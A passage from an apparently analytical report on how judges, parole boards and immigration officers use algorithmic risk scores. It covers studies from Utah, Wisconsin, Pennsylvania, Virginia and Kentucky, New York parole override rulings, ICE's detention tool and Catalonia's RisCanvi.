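The paper gives each combination of the tool's proposal and the judge's decision as a share of all cases in the group, so the rate at which judges granted proposed releases has to be calculated. In the cases where judges did not have the score, the tool proposed release without cash bail 66.0% of the time. Judges granted it in 13.3% of all cases and required cash bail in the other 52.7%, so they granted 20.2% of the proposed releases. In the cases where judges had the score, the tool proposed release 64.1% of the time and judges granted it in 18.0% of all cases, or 28.1% of the proposed releases.

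The 52.7% is easy to mistake for the share of release recommendations that judges rejected. That share was actually about 80%.

The same method gives the figures for the other cases and for overall agreement. The table sets them beside the results from Wisconsin.

| What the tool proposed | Judge agreed without seeing the score | Judge agreed after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
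| Wisconsin: cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| **Wisconsin: all cases** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Utah: anything stricter | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| **Utah: all cases** | **42.3%** | **48.3%** |

The left-hand column contains the blind baselines. In Utah, judges rejected about 72% of the tool's proposals to release someone when they saw the score, and would have rejected about 80% without it. The score therefore led to release in roughly 8 more of every 100 such cases. Without the baseline, the 72% rejection rate would wrongly suggest that judges ignored the score. With thousands of cases in each group, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance.

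In Utah, the score moved judges only towards leniency. When the tool recommended something stricter than release, judges already agreed about 85% of the time, and the score made no clear difference. In Wisconsin, the larger shift was towards cash bail. This fits the judges' starting points, since Wisconsin's judges were usually more lenient than the tool when they disagreed with it, and Utah's were usually harsher. In both states, the score brought judges slightly closer to the tool, but most of the disagreement remained.

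Utah's judges decided from written materials alone, so their overrides cannot have been responses to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's plea. They did have the officer's account of the arrest, which the PSA does not use, and they may have given the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool's designers did. They may also have been reluctant to release anyone based on a few paragraphs.

*Triage Score* suggests another reason why a judge might accept a prediction and still reject the action based on it. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but not whether intervention would help. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups:

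- "Safe" defendants would not be rearrested with or without cash bail.
- "Preventable" cases would be rearrested only if the judge released them without it.
- "Backlash" cases would be rearrested only if the judge imposed it.
- "Hopeless" cases would be rearrested either way.

A high risk score does not show whether cash bail would prevent a rearrest. A defendant with a high score may be someone who would be rearrested with or without bail, in which case bail adds hardship without preventing the crime. Parole boards face the same problem when they decide whether a condition of release, such as a curfew or a course, would reduce a person's risk.

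The Utah results exclude some defendants because the state's software could not score people whose out-of-state records it could not read. The reviews were also much quicker than parole hearings.

### Pennsylvania's parole board

The best evidence on parole comes from Pennsylvania. *Projecting Violent Re-Offending in a Parole Population* (Berk, 2022) reports that the state's parole board worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a random forest to forecast violent reoffending. By the spring of 2013, decision makers were receiving the forecasts before they interviewed prisoners.

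In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017), Berk then used separate methods to evaluate the forecasts' effects on the board's decisions and on later rearrests. For the decisions, he used a close approximation to a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researchers' control determine which cases get the forecast. If those circumstances are unrelated to the prisoners, the cases with and without a forecast are comparable, much as if a lottery had assigned the forecasts.

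To analyse rearrests, Berk used a generalised form of regression discontinuity. The basic design compares people just above and just below a cut-off that determines who receives something. The two groups are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in rearrests at the cut-off is probably an effect of what one group received.

The board released about the same share of prisoners as before, but the forecasts appeared to change which prisoners it released. On balance, the evidence suggested that rearrests fell for both violent and non-violent crimes.

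An invented example shows how these results fit together. A board considers 1,000 prisoners, of whom 600 have a 10% chance of rearrest and 400 have a 40% chance. It releases 600 people before it starts using forecasts and the same number afterward.

| | Before the forecasts | After the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Released from the lower-risk group | 400 | 480 |
| Released from the higher-risk group | 200 | 120 |
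| Total released | 600 | 600 |
| Expected rearrests | 40 + 80 = 120 | 48 + 48 = 96 |

The release rate stays at 60% while rearrests fall by a fifth. The board has clearly used the forecasts, even though its release rate did not change.

Several differences may explain why Berk's results are more encouraging than those from Wisconsin. A parole refusal keeps someone in prison, whereas cash bail often does not keep them in jail. The Pennsylvania forecasts separated violent from non-violent reoffending, which Berk considers particularly useful. The board also had the forecast before the interview, so members could ask about whatever worried them.

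But the evidence is weaker, because a natural experiment can mislead if the cases with forecasts differed from the rest in some way nobody recorded, and because Berk was evaluating forecasts he had helped develop. The study shows that a parole board can use a score without changing how many people it releases. It does not establish that other boards would do the same, particularly with the simpler tools most of them have.

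### Virginia's sentencing judges

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to help judges find low-risk people who did not need to go to prison. Judges kept full discretion. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the tool's effect using sentencing records rather than a randomised trial, so its estimates depend on how well the analysis could separate that effect from other changes.

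Judges did respond to the scores. In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2019, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores. As in Wisconsin, the changes largely offset each other. Overall incarceration did not fall, and the researchers detected no benefit to public safety.

Stevenson points out in an abstract for the Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) that judges were explicitly told the tool was supposed to reduce the prison population, which makes it striking that incarceration did not fall. A tool meant to identify people for release can also draw attention to people who look dangerous, and nothing in Virginia's system stopped judges from using it for both purposes.

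Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. One would expect the opposite if people grew complacent and left more of the decision to the tool. The decline also means that a trial in a tool's first year may overstate its lasting effect. The reason for the decline is unclear from the records. Judges may have found the scores uninformative, or the initial push to use them may have worn off.

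Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the tool. The first three were associated with milder sentences, but black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score.

Judges' departures from the tool based on age have a plausible justification. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool gives them higher scores, but many judges consider young offenders less to blame. If judges had followed the tool strictly, young people would have received longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac see these systematic departures as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing reoffending, which sentencing law allows.

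This justification does not work for race. A judge may have known something about an individual defendant that called for a longer sentence, but a consistent gap between black and white defendants with the same score is hard to explain by mercy or blame. In Virginia, judges' discretion protected one group from a harsh feature of the tool but made outcomes worse for another. A similar problem arose with bail in Kentucky, where judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

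Some of this would also apply to parole. A board may also want to consider youth, but it has less reason than a sentencing judge to weigh blame, because the sentence already reflects it.

### What the reviews add

A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, combined 22 observational studies of risk tools. It found that using the tools was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

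The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 40% of defendants went to jail when judges had no tool, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 0.63 gives odds of 0.42, which correspond to about 30% of defendants going to jail. Similarly, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, although a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of people in jail would matter a great deal to a court or a county. The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution than the size of the reductions. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Places that adopt a risk tool often change their bail rules, staff or policies at about the same time, so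 researchers who compare outcomes before and after can mistake the effects of the whole reform for those of the tool.

The reviews have found little evidence that tools widen racial gaps, but this is only weakly reassuring because there are few good studies. Lawson and colleagues, who examined 21 articles on the question in 2024, also noted this shortage.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who give most weight to the Wisconsin trial, conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The Utah figures support this conclusion, since agreement rose by only six points. Pennsylvania's parole board is a partial exception, because a modest change in whom it released seems to have reduced rearrests.

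### Why judges ignore scores

Trials can measure how often judges depart from a tool but not their reasoning. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the PSA for bail. The judges described a tension between the statistical score and their own attempts to learn about a defendant's life. They looked at criminal history and past violence partly to judge how blameworthy the person was, although a bail decision is supposed to be about future risk. They disagreed about whether such tools were biased against people of colour.

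The researchers interpret these accounts with a model from psychology, in which judges first reach a quick intuitive answer and then sometimes correct it by deliberate thought. The "override" in the paper's title refers to this correction, not to a rejection of the score. A risk score that differs from a judge's hunch could prompt the correction by giving the judge a reason to stop, but the researchers did not test this in the interviews.

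Judges who decide dozens of cases in a session may also use shortcuts that limit a score's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. If a judge mostly follows the prosecutor's recommendation, a score will change the decision only when the prosecutor considers it.

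Judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about the tool for *Ghosting the Machine*. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to use it.

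Judges' most common complaint was that the tool gave them no helpful information. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the risk scores. The revised tool only encouraged them to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants, usually in a presentence report. In many counties, these reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk assessment.

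Following the tool could also harm the people it was meant to help. A report can take 60 days, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. Probation officers, who write the reports, feared they could not handle the extra work.

Distrust played a smaller part. Many judges worried about racial bias or thought experience was a better guide, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most wanted more data at sentencing, and over half would have liked information such as which programmes work best for people with drug problems. Even judges who called themselves "cheerleaders" for risk assessment dismissed this tool.

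Pruss describes the judges' behaviour as algorithm aversion and attributes it to how the courts and the commission were organised. The label fits poorly if aversion means giving a tool too little weight, because a judge who ignores a prompt to order an unhelpful report may be giving the prompt the right weight. The case is also only indirect evidence of how judges respond to risk scores, since these judges never received one.

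Pruss, who concludes that courts should abandon such tools, planned the interviews with a group that campaigns against life imprisonment. That might have influenced the questions, but the commission's own early data also showed that the tool had no effect.

In the same state, the parole board received a forecast before each interview and seems to have changed whom it released, while sentencing judges received a suggestion to order paperwork and carried on as before. The difference in what the two tools offered is a simpler explanation for this than any general attitude to algorithms.

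### What the averages can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on scores and should calm fears of automation bias. They cite frequent overrides and the declining use of scores in Virginia. Their conclusion is a fair reading of the average effects, but it is much less convincing about individual reviewers or release from prison.

In Wisconsin, showing judges the printout removed about a fifth of the disagreements. That would happen if every judge deferred to it in a fifth of the cases they would otherwise have decided differently or, assuming equal caseloads, if one judge in five always deferred and the others never did. Under the second pattern, a fifth of defendants would receive only a nominal review.

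Averages also combine different kinds of case, so a tool with a small average effect could still largely determine the outcome for people in one risk band. The 13-point shift among Wisconsin defendants with a score of 5 was more than twice the overall rise in agreement. In Utah, the score changed decisions almost only when it favoured release.

Even a small shift towards the score may be too much if the score contains little information. Danser and colleagues found that rates of missed court dates were surprisingly similar across the PSA's scores in Dane County. Some of the defendants who scored 5 may have had to find $500 because of a score that barely predicted whether they would miss court.

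Agreement rates are also a poor way to detect errors of omission. A low score may lead a judge to skim the officer's account, but if the judge would have released most low-scoring defendants anyway, the case looks like ordinary agreement. To find such errors, researchers would need to know what the judge read as well as the decision.

The largest gap in this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from American judges, who have long experience of deciding alone and whose independence the law protects. Prison staff work for the agency that chose the tool, and a manager may ask them to explain why they departed from its rating. In Catalonia, prison staff almost never change the rating.

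Corrections staff do not always defer to risk scores, however. DeMichele and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which probation officers filled in the required risk assessments but rarely used the scores to decide how to supervise people. An agency that checks only for completed forms will not notice when officers don't use the scores.

The use of risk scores may vary as much within a single parole board as between states. Before the 2024 law, Louisiana's board members were divided over the score, so their average use of it would have looked moderate even though some members treated it as decisive.

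## What it costs a reviewer to override

A reviewer who disagrees with a risk tool usually has to do more work than one who agrees with it. The reviewer may have to make a few more clicks or write an explanation, and at some agencies a supervisor can reverse the decision. Reviewers can also expect more blame if they release someone against the tool's recommendation and that person commits a crime. All of this gives reviewers reasons unrelated to the case to agree with the tool.

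| Cost of departing | Invented example | Easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra clicks | "Accept" takes one click, while "reject" opens three more screens | Click "accept" |
| Written reasons | Refusing parole to someone with a low score requires a paragraph of explanation | Grant parole, or paste in a stock phrase |
| A supervisor's approval | A manager must sign any release that the tool advised against | Detain |
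| Time | Each rejection takes ten minutes, and thirty cases are waiting | Accept when the queue is long |
| Blame | A newspaper reports that an official ignored a "high" score | Follow the tool, or detain whatever it recommends |

Extra work changes a reviewer's decision only if it is more than the reviewer is willing to do to get the decision they prefer. Suppose a parole board member would do up to ten minutes of extra work in a close case and up to an hour in a clear one. If only refusals require 15 minutes of writing, the member will grant parole in close cases they would otherwise have refused, but will still refuse it in the clear ones. If grants also require 15 minutes of writing, the member has no reason to switch.

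Making only one option more burdensome for the reviewer therefore pushes decisions towards the other. Kentucky did this to money bail, which favoured release, and the US immigration service did it to release, which favoured detention.

### Kentucky's default

Kentucky's House Bill 463 (2011) made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores and required judges to give a reason for departing from it.

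Albright reports that a judge could meet the requirement to give a reason by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the court "shall order" release without money up front if the defendant is unlikely to flee, miss the trial or endanger anyone. A judge who calls the defendant a flight risk has found that the defendant does not meet this condition, so release is not mandatory.

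Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, compared the results with what would have happened if judges had always followed the default. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen from 63% to 100%. Instead, it rose to 67%, and within a couple of years the release rate was lower than before the law.

The default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, but the median judge granted it to only 37% of them. Some judges followed the default more than 70% of the time and others almost never did, although the law required all of them to give the same brief reason for an override. That requirement was too small a burden to sway a judge who firmly preferred money bail.

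The later decline is harder to interpret because Kentucky replaced its scoring tool in mid-2013 and the mix of people arrested may also have changed. But judges still had to give reasons while the release rate fell, so the requirement was not enough to preserve the early gain.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright found that the default had a much larger effect on bail decisions than on releases, which rose by four percentage points. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and after it the rate rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half.

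These results are compatible because many defendants pay money bail and go home. If 15 more defendants in every 100 avoid money bail, but 11 of them would have paid it, only four more people leave jail. The two analyses cover different sets of cases, so the figure of 11 is only an illustration.

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it impossible to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky added its recommendation by law when its risk bands were already in use. Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the cases before and after it comparable.

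For defendants with low and moderate scores, the rate of release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. It did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants. They received no recommendation, so changes in their bail reflect what else was happening in the courts at the time.

Albright then examined the cases closest to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points got the lenient recommendation, and those with 14 did not. After the law, those with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

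The recommendation did not cause that whole gap. The label also changed at the cut-off, from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was already 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves the effect of the recommendation:

12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

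Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so an extra 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

This estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk band, which some may have ignored before. Albright checked this at the boundary between the low and moderate bands, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Before the law, defendants just below that boundary were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 9.9 points. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that judges had already been using the bands in about 80% of cases.

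Judges who started using the bands because of the law could therefore account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation's own effect would then be between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. This range does not allow for chance variation, which could be considerable because less than three months of data came from before the law.

A simpler check gave a similar result. Albright selected defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A judge could see that these people were low risk without hearing the label, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

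Albright's design separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score, but not from the effect of having to give a reason for overriding it. The recommendation and the duty to give a reason began on the same day and applied to the same defendants, so the 30–40% is the combined effect of the two.

### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less costly to the judge. In her model, the judge compares two expected costs:

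cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of detaining someone

cost of release = chance of a new arrest or missed court date × blame for having released the defendant

In a hypothetical case, a judge rates the harm of detaining a defendant at 2 and the harm of being blamed if the defendant is released and fails at 8. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, so its expected harm is 1. The defendant has a 20% chance of failing if released, so the expected harm of release is 1.6. The judge therefore sets money bail.

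Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge expects to take only half the blame if something goes wrong. The expected penalty for release falls to 0.8, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the predicted risk is still 20%.

Judges set lenient bail more often when given the recommendation, even though it was based on a risk band they could already hear. This suggests that they did not treat the recommendation only as information about risk. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

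Other explanations also fit. Judges may have followed the default because they thought the legislature was entitled to set one, or because agreeing was less trouble than explaining why they disagreed. Albright supports the theory about blame with examples rather than a direct measure. Judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

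The Florida prediction experiment offers some support, since participants deferred to the program more when they lost money only for overriding it and being wrong. A judge who is blamed for a mistake only if nobody recommended the decision is in a similar position.

Elections can add to the blame a judge faces. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. Kentucky elects its judges, while New Jersey's are appointed by the governor, and two successive governors there supported reform. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced risk assessment, but this was part of a much wider change to bail, so the comparison does not establish how much the judges' job security mattered.

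Parole board members face a similar risk of blame, but a tool's recommendation may protect them less. A panel that has read a full dossier and questioned the prisoner will find it harder to say it merely followed the tool than a bail judge would after a few minutes on the phone.

### A racial gap in departures

Kentucky's default helped white defendants much more than black ones. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants. Before the law, the rates were about 31% and 30%.

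Even if judges had followed every recommendation, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average and fewer of them qualified for the lenient default. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. White defendants were also more likely to avoid money bail than black defendants with the same score.

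Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose between judges rather than within one judge's courtroom. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw a larger share of black defendants had responded less to the recommendation, by about four points for every additional 10 percentage points in that share.

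Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection. But those counties differ in other ways, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. Whatever the cause, judges in different places responded differently to the same statewide rule, and this produced a racial gap. A parole board could have the same problem if its panels serve different prisons.

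### New York's rule for refusing parole

New York's parole board must consider a prisoner's COMPAS scores, which cover matters such as future violence, rearrest and absconding. Since 2017, a regulation has required the board, when it refuses release against those scores, to name any scale it departs from and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". The rule applies only to refusals, so it does not require a panel to explain releasing someone with high scores.

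This one-sided requirement has a reasonable defence. Board members are already under pressure to refuse release, because the only mistakes the public sees are mistaken releases. Making it harder to write a refusal when the score is low may offset some of that pressure.

A stock phrase can defeat the purpose of requiring reviewers to explain an override, as the parole board's decision on Dexter Robinson shows. Robinson had the lowest possible risk ratings for future violence, rearrest and absconding. The board denied him parole in April 2018, saying it had considered the statutory factors and that his release would not be compatible with the welfare of society. A judge upheld the decision in January 2019, finding that it had a rational basis.

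Robinson asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that she had overlooked the departure rule. She agreed two months later. In *Robinson v Stanford* (Supreme Court, Dutchess County, 2019), she ruled that the board's conclusion contradicted the scores and that its general statement did not explain why. She ordered a new interview within 60 days. This time she had applied the departure rule, which is why she rejected a formula she had accepted in her first review.

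In *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2020), the board had refused parole to George Hill, who had shot and seriously injured a police officer at 19 and had served more than 28 years. It described his risk scores as "mixed". They were low except for a medium score on history of violence, so "mixed" was not exactly false, but it did not explain why the board thought he would reoffend. The board refused him again on similar grounds while the case was pending. The court found that the board had focused solely on the crime, and ordered an interview with a new panel.

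A board that names the scales it is departing from must also explain why. Yvette Green, who was serving 25 years to life for murder, had low risk scores, and a board member said during the interview that she was glad to see them. The board's decision acknowledged the scores but nevertheless departed from them, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", without saying why. In *Green v Towns* (2024), a judge of the Supreme Court, New York County, set aside the refusal to release Green because the board had neither specified a scale nor given an individualized reason. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the board's words, which the judge had quoted, but the second is clearly right.

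The 2025 case is the most demanding. Susan Cobaugh had paid a man to kill her business partner, and she pleaded guilty to murder in 2004. Her scores were low in every category. The board departed from her score for absconding because she had left New York after the murder. It cited a specific scale and a fact about her own case, which is much closer to an individualized reason than the wording in the other cases.

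In *Matter of Cobaugh v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2025), a judge of the Supreme Court, New York County, still found the board's written decision inadequate. The board had not discussed the other scores or considered whether twenty years of rehabilitation had changed the risk that the applicant would abscond. The first 15 pages of the 26-page interview transcript dealt only with the crime. The board offered to write a more detailed decision, but that could not have made up for questions the first panel never asked. The judge ordered a new interview with a new panel.

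Under these rulings, the board still does not have to discuss every factor or weigh them equally, and Cobaugh's new panel could lawfully refuse her again. A panel might also accept that someone is low risk but refuse release because it would make the crime seem less serious, which is a separate ground in the statute. The panel could then argue that it had not departed from the scores. But courts have held that the seriousness of the crime cannot be the only reason for refusal.

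All four rulings come from trial courts, and each concerns a prisoner who eventually won. They do not show how many stock refusals go unchallenged or survive in court, though Robinson's first defeat suggests that some survive.

Most of the harm from a bad explanation also falls on the prisoner. The board refused Green in July 2022, and the court did not rule until May 2024. Cobaugh won a new interview after the board's appeals unit found that a 2023 refusal lacked an adequate explanation, but the next panel also refused her and she had to go to court. In each case, the board had to hold another interview while the prisoner stayed in prison. A panel member who expects no consequence beyond another interview, perhaps two years later, has little reason to spend an extra hour on the decision.

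### Immigration tools: making release the exception

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people who may face deportation. As in a bail decision, officers consider danger and flight risk. But they work for the agency seeking to deport the person and lack a judge's independence.

Until June 2017, ICE's risk-assessment program could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release recommendation. Defense One's *DHS Alters Immigrant 'Risk-Assessment System' to Recommend Detention Every Time* (2018) quotes the agency as saying it wanted to align its processes with an executive order on border security. An ICE spokesperson quoted by ABA Journal confirmed the change and said that ICE officers always made the final decision.

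Officers could still release people, but they now had to override the program manually to do so, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group that sought records of the change. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could often agree with the program, but afterwards the same decision required an override or a referral.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) measures the effect of the change by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The program was now recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers followed its recommendations almost as often as before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against a recommendation to detain.

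The fall was only five percentage points, despite the drastic change, because releases were already rare. Officers had rejected well over half of the program's release recommendations while it still made them, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Hausman knows of no other setting in which judges or officials followed detention advice so completely, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain it.

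Officers may have deferred to their managers more than to the prediction. A change in the software showed them what the agency wanted, and a supervisor could enforce it. Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain the program's algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that its recommendations were driven by political preferences rather than evidence about flight or danger.

Unlike Albright's results, Hausman's do not isolate the effect of the recommendation. When ICE removed it, the agency also changed the flight-risk scores and sharply reduced the number of cases it referred to supervisors, so the halving of releases is the combined effect of these changes.

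Local figures suggest that officers may exercise little individual judgment. The Intercept (2020) reported that ICE's New York office had departed from the program in less than 1% of cases since 2017. According to a lawsuit against the agency, immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE detained. The judges may have had more evidence by then, and one side of a legal dispute supplied the 40% figure. But even a much lower figure would be hard to reconcile with careful review by the officers.

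Officials who use a British immigration tool reportedly must explain themselves when they reject its advice but not when they accept it. If so, accepting the advice would save effort whether it was lenient or harsh, and the record would not show whether an official who agreed had considered the case carefully. Establishing that officials defer to the tool would also require figures on how often they reject its advice and what they decide without it.

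### Which costs make reviewers think

Extra clicks and supervisor approval give reviewers no reason to read the file more closely. The clicks take the same effort whether the override is wise or foolish. Approval could improve decisions if the supervisor examined the case independently, but at ICE, supervisors' decisions shifted in the direction the agency had chosen. An officer in that position learns to predict what the supervisor will decide.

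Fear of blame is no better at making reviewers think, because they can avoid blame by choosing whichever decision is easier to defend. In Kentucky, this fear may have led judges to release people they would otherwise have kept in jail. It also pushes a reviewer towards detention when a tool rates someone high risk, even if the reviewer has good evidence that the rating is wrong.

Requiring written reasons is more promising. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on New York City police, who made fewer street stops after they had to document each one more fully. A larger share of their searches found contraband, which suggests that they gave up weaker stops more often than stronger ones. A burden unrelated to the quality of the decision would not necessarily have that effect. The officers were not reviewing a score, so this is only indirect evidence about parole.

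One difference from Kentucky's rule is how specific the explanation must be. "Flight risk" fits almost any defendant, so a judge can say it without considering the particular one. A reason that has to connect a given score to a fact in the case is harder to reuse. Someone must also be able to reject inadequate reasons. New York's courts have done so, but they review only the cases that prisoners bring, and they do so late. The board's own appeals unit could act sooner, but it upheld the decisions to deny parole to Green, Hill and Cobaugh, which the courts later set aside.

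An agency could also require written reasons for a random sample of cases instead of for every departure from the tool. Suppose a bail judge decides 200 cases a month and departs from the tool in 50 of them. At five minutes each, explaining those departures takes just over four hours. Explaining 50 randomly chosen cases would take the same time, but departing from the tool would add no work, and the agency would learn how the judge reached decisions that agreed with the tool as well as those that didn't. If the judge knew which cases needed reasons before seeing the score, the requirement could prompt them to think through the decision instead of justifying it afterward. No court in these studies has tried this.

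Random selection would not suit parole refusals, because every refused prisoner needs reasons in order to challenge the decision. The board could instead require equally detailed reasons for every refusal and release, whatever the score. The paperwork would then be equal, but a board member would still expect more blame for a release that went wrong than for a needless refusal. A board that wants its members to weigh both errors fairly may therefore have good grounds for making refusals harder to write, as New York does.

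## What override rates and directions show

Override figures are often the easiest evidence to collect about a review, because a computer can count how often decisions differ from the tool's output, but they are easy to misread.

### Reading an override record

The table shows an invented parole board on which four members have each decided 200 cases alone. For each member, the tool recommended release in 120 cases and refusal in 80.

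| Member | Harsh overrides | Lenient overrides | Override rate | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2% | Four different reasons |
| B | 38 | 2 | 20% | "Serious offence" 38 times |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10% | No reason more than three times |
| D | 0 | 16 | 8% | "Good conduct in prison" nine times |
| **Board** | **50** | **30** | **10%** | |

The override rate is the share of decisions that depart from the tool. This board overrode the tool in 80 of 800 cases, so its override rate is 10% and its agreement rate is 90%.

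Board members were almost equally willing to depart from the tool in either direction, rejecting 50 of its 480 release recommendations (10.4%) and 30 of its 320 refusal recommendations (9.4%). The raw counts make the board look stricter than these rates do, because a member can make a harsh override only when the tool recommends release, and it recommended release more often than refusal.

The four members' override rates range from 2% to 20%. Some of this variation is due to chance. If all four had the same underlying rate of 10%, each would usually make between 12 and 28 overrides in 200 cases. A made four and B made 40, both well outside that range. If the board assigns cases at random, a prisoner's chance of an override depends partly on which member reviews the case.

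B gave the same reason for 38 of 40 overrides, which helps to explain B's high rate. This looks more like a personal rule about serious offences than a response to something unusual in each file. C's reasons vary more, though a member can also vary the wording without reading much of the file.

Change in override rates over time is the hardest measure to interpret. Suppose a reviewer's override rate was 12% in the first year and 2% in the third. The reviewer may have learned that the tool was usually right, or may have given up overriding scores they disagreed with. The agency may also have improved the tool or sent the reviewer easier cases, so anyone reading the record needs the dates of those changes.

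### How RisCanvi produces a rating

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. Psychologists, lawyers, social workers and educators interview each prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter answers about risk factors. The software rates the risk of five outcomes: violent reoffending, reoffending of any kind, violence in prison, self-harm, and breaking the terms of leave or of the sentence.

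Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, describes two forms. The short form has ten questions and rates each outcome low or high. If any rating is high, staff complete the full form, which has 43 questions and rates each outcome low, medium or high. For prisoners convicted of violent crimes, staff go straight to the full form.

The audit shows how the short form calculates the risk of violence in prison. A history of violence, earlier misconduct in prison, and a drug or alcohol problem each add three points. Lack of money adds two, and having already been sentenced subtracts three. The cut-off for high risk is five points. A sentenced man with a history of violence and no money therefore scores two and is rated low risk. If he were awaiting trial, he would score five and reach the cut-off.

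RisCanvi's models for violent reoffending work in a similar way, with weights that experts chose in 2010. The models for general reoffending and for breaking the terms of a sentence use logistic regression, which fits the weights to past data. When the auditors examined these models, their weights and cut-offs had not changed since May 2017.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 staff used RisCanvi daily, of whom 100 were validators. Validators decide whether the answers their colleagues entered match the risk level the software produced. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the two matched "in 95% of cases, if not more".

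Officials use RisCanvi's ratings when they decide on short leave, transfers between prisons and parole. Desmarais reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that a judge considering parole receives a report that includes the tool's conclusions, and that staff see the three levels as red, yellow and green. Camps said a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it. But Castillo Ocaranza, who studied the tool's alternative models with Singh, calls RisCanvi the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition.

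A validator's override changes the risk rating but does not decide whether the prisoner is released. Someone later in the process can still ignore the change, as Catalan prosecutors reportedly did when they cited the original high scores to oppose parole.

### How many ratings the validators could correct

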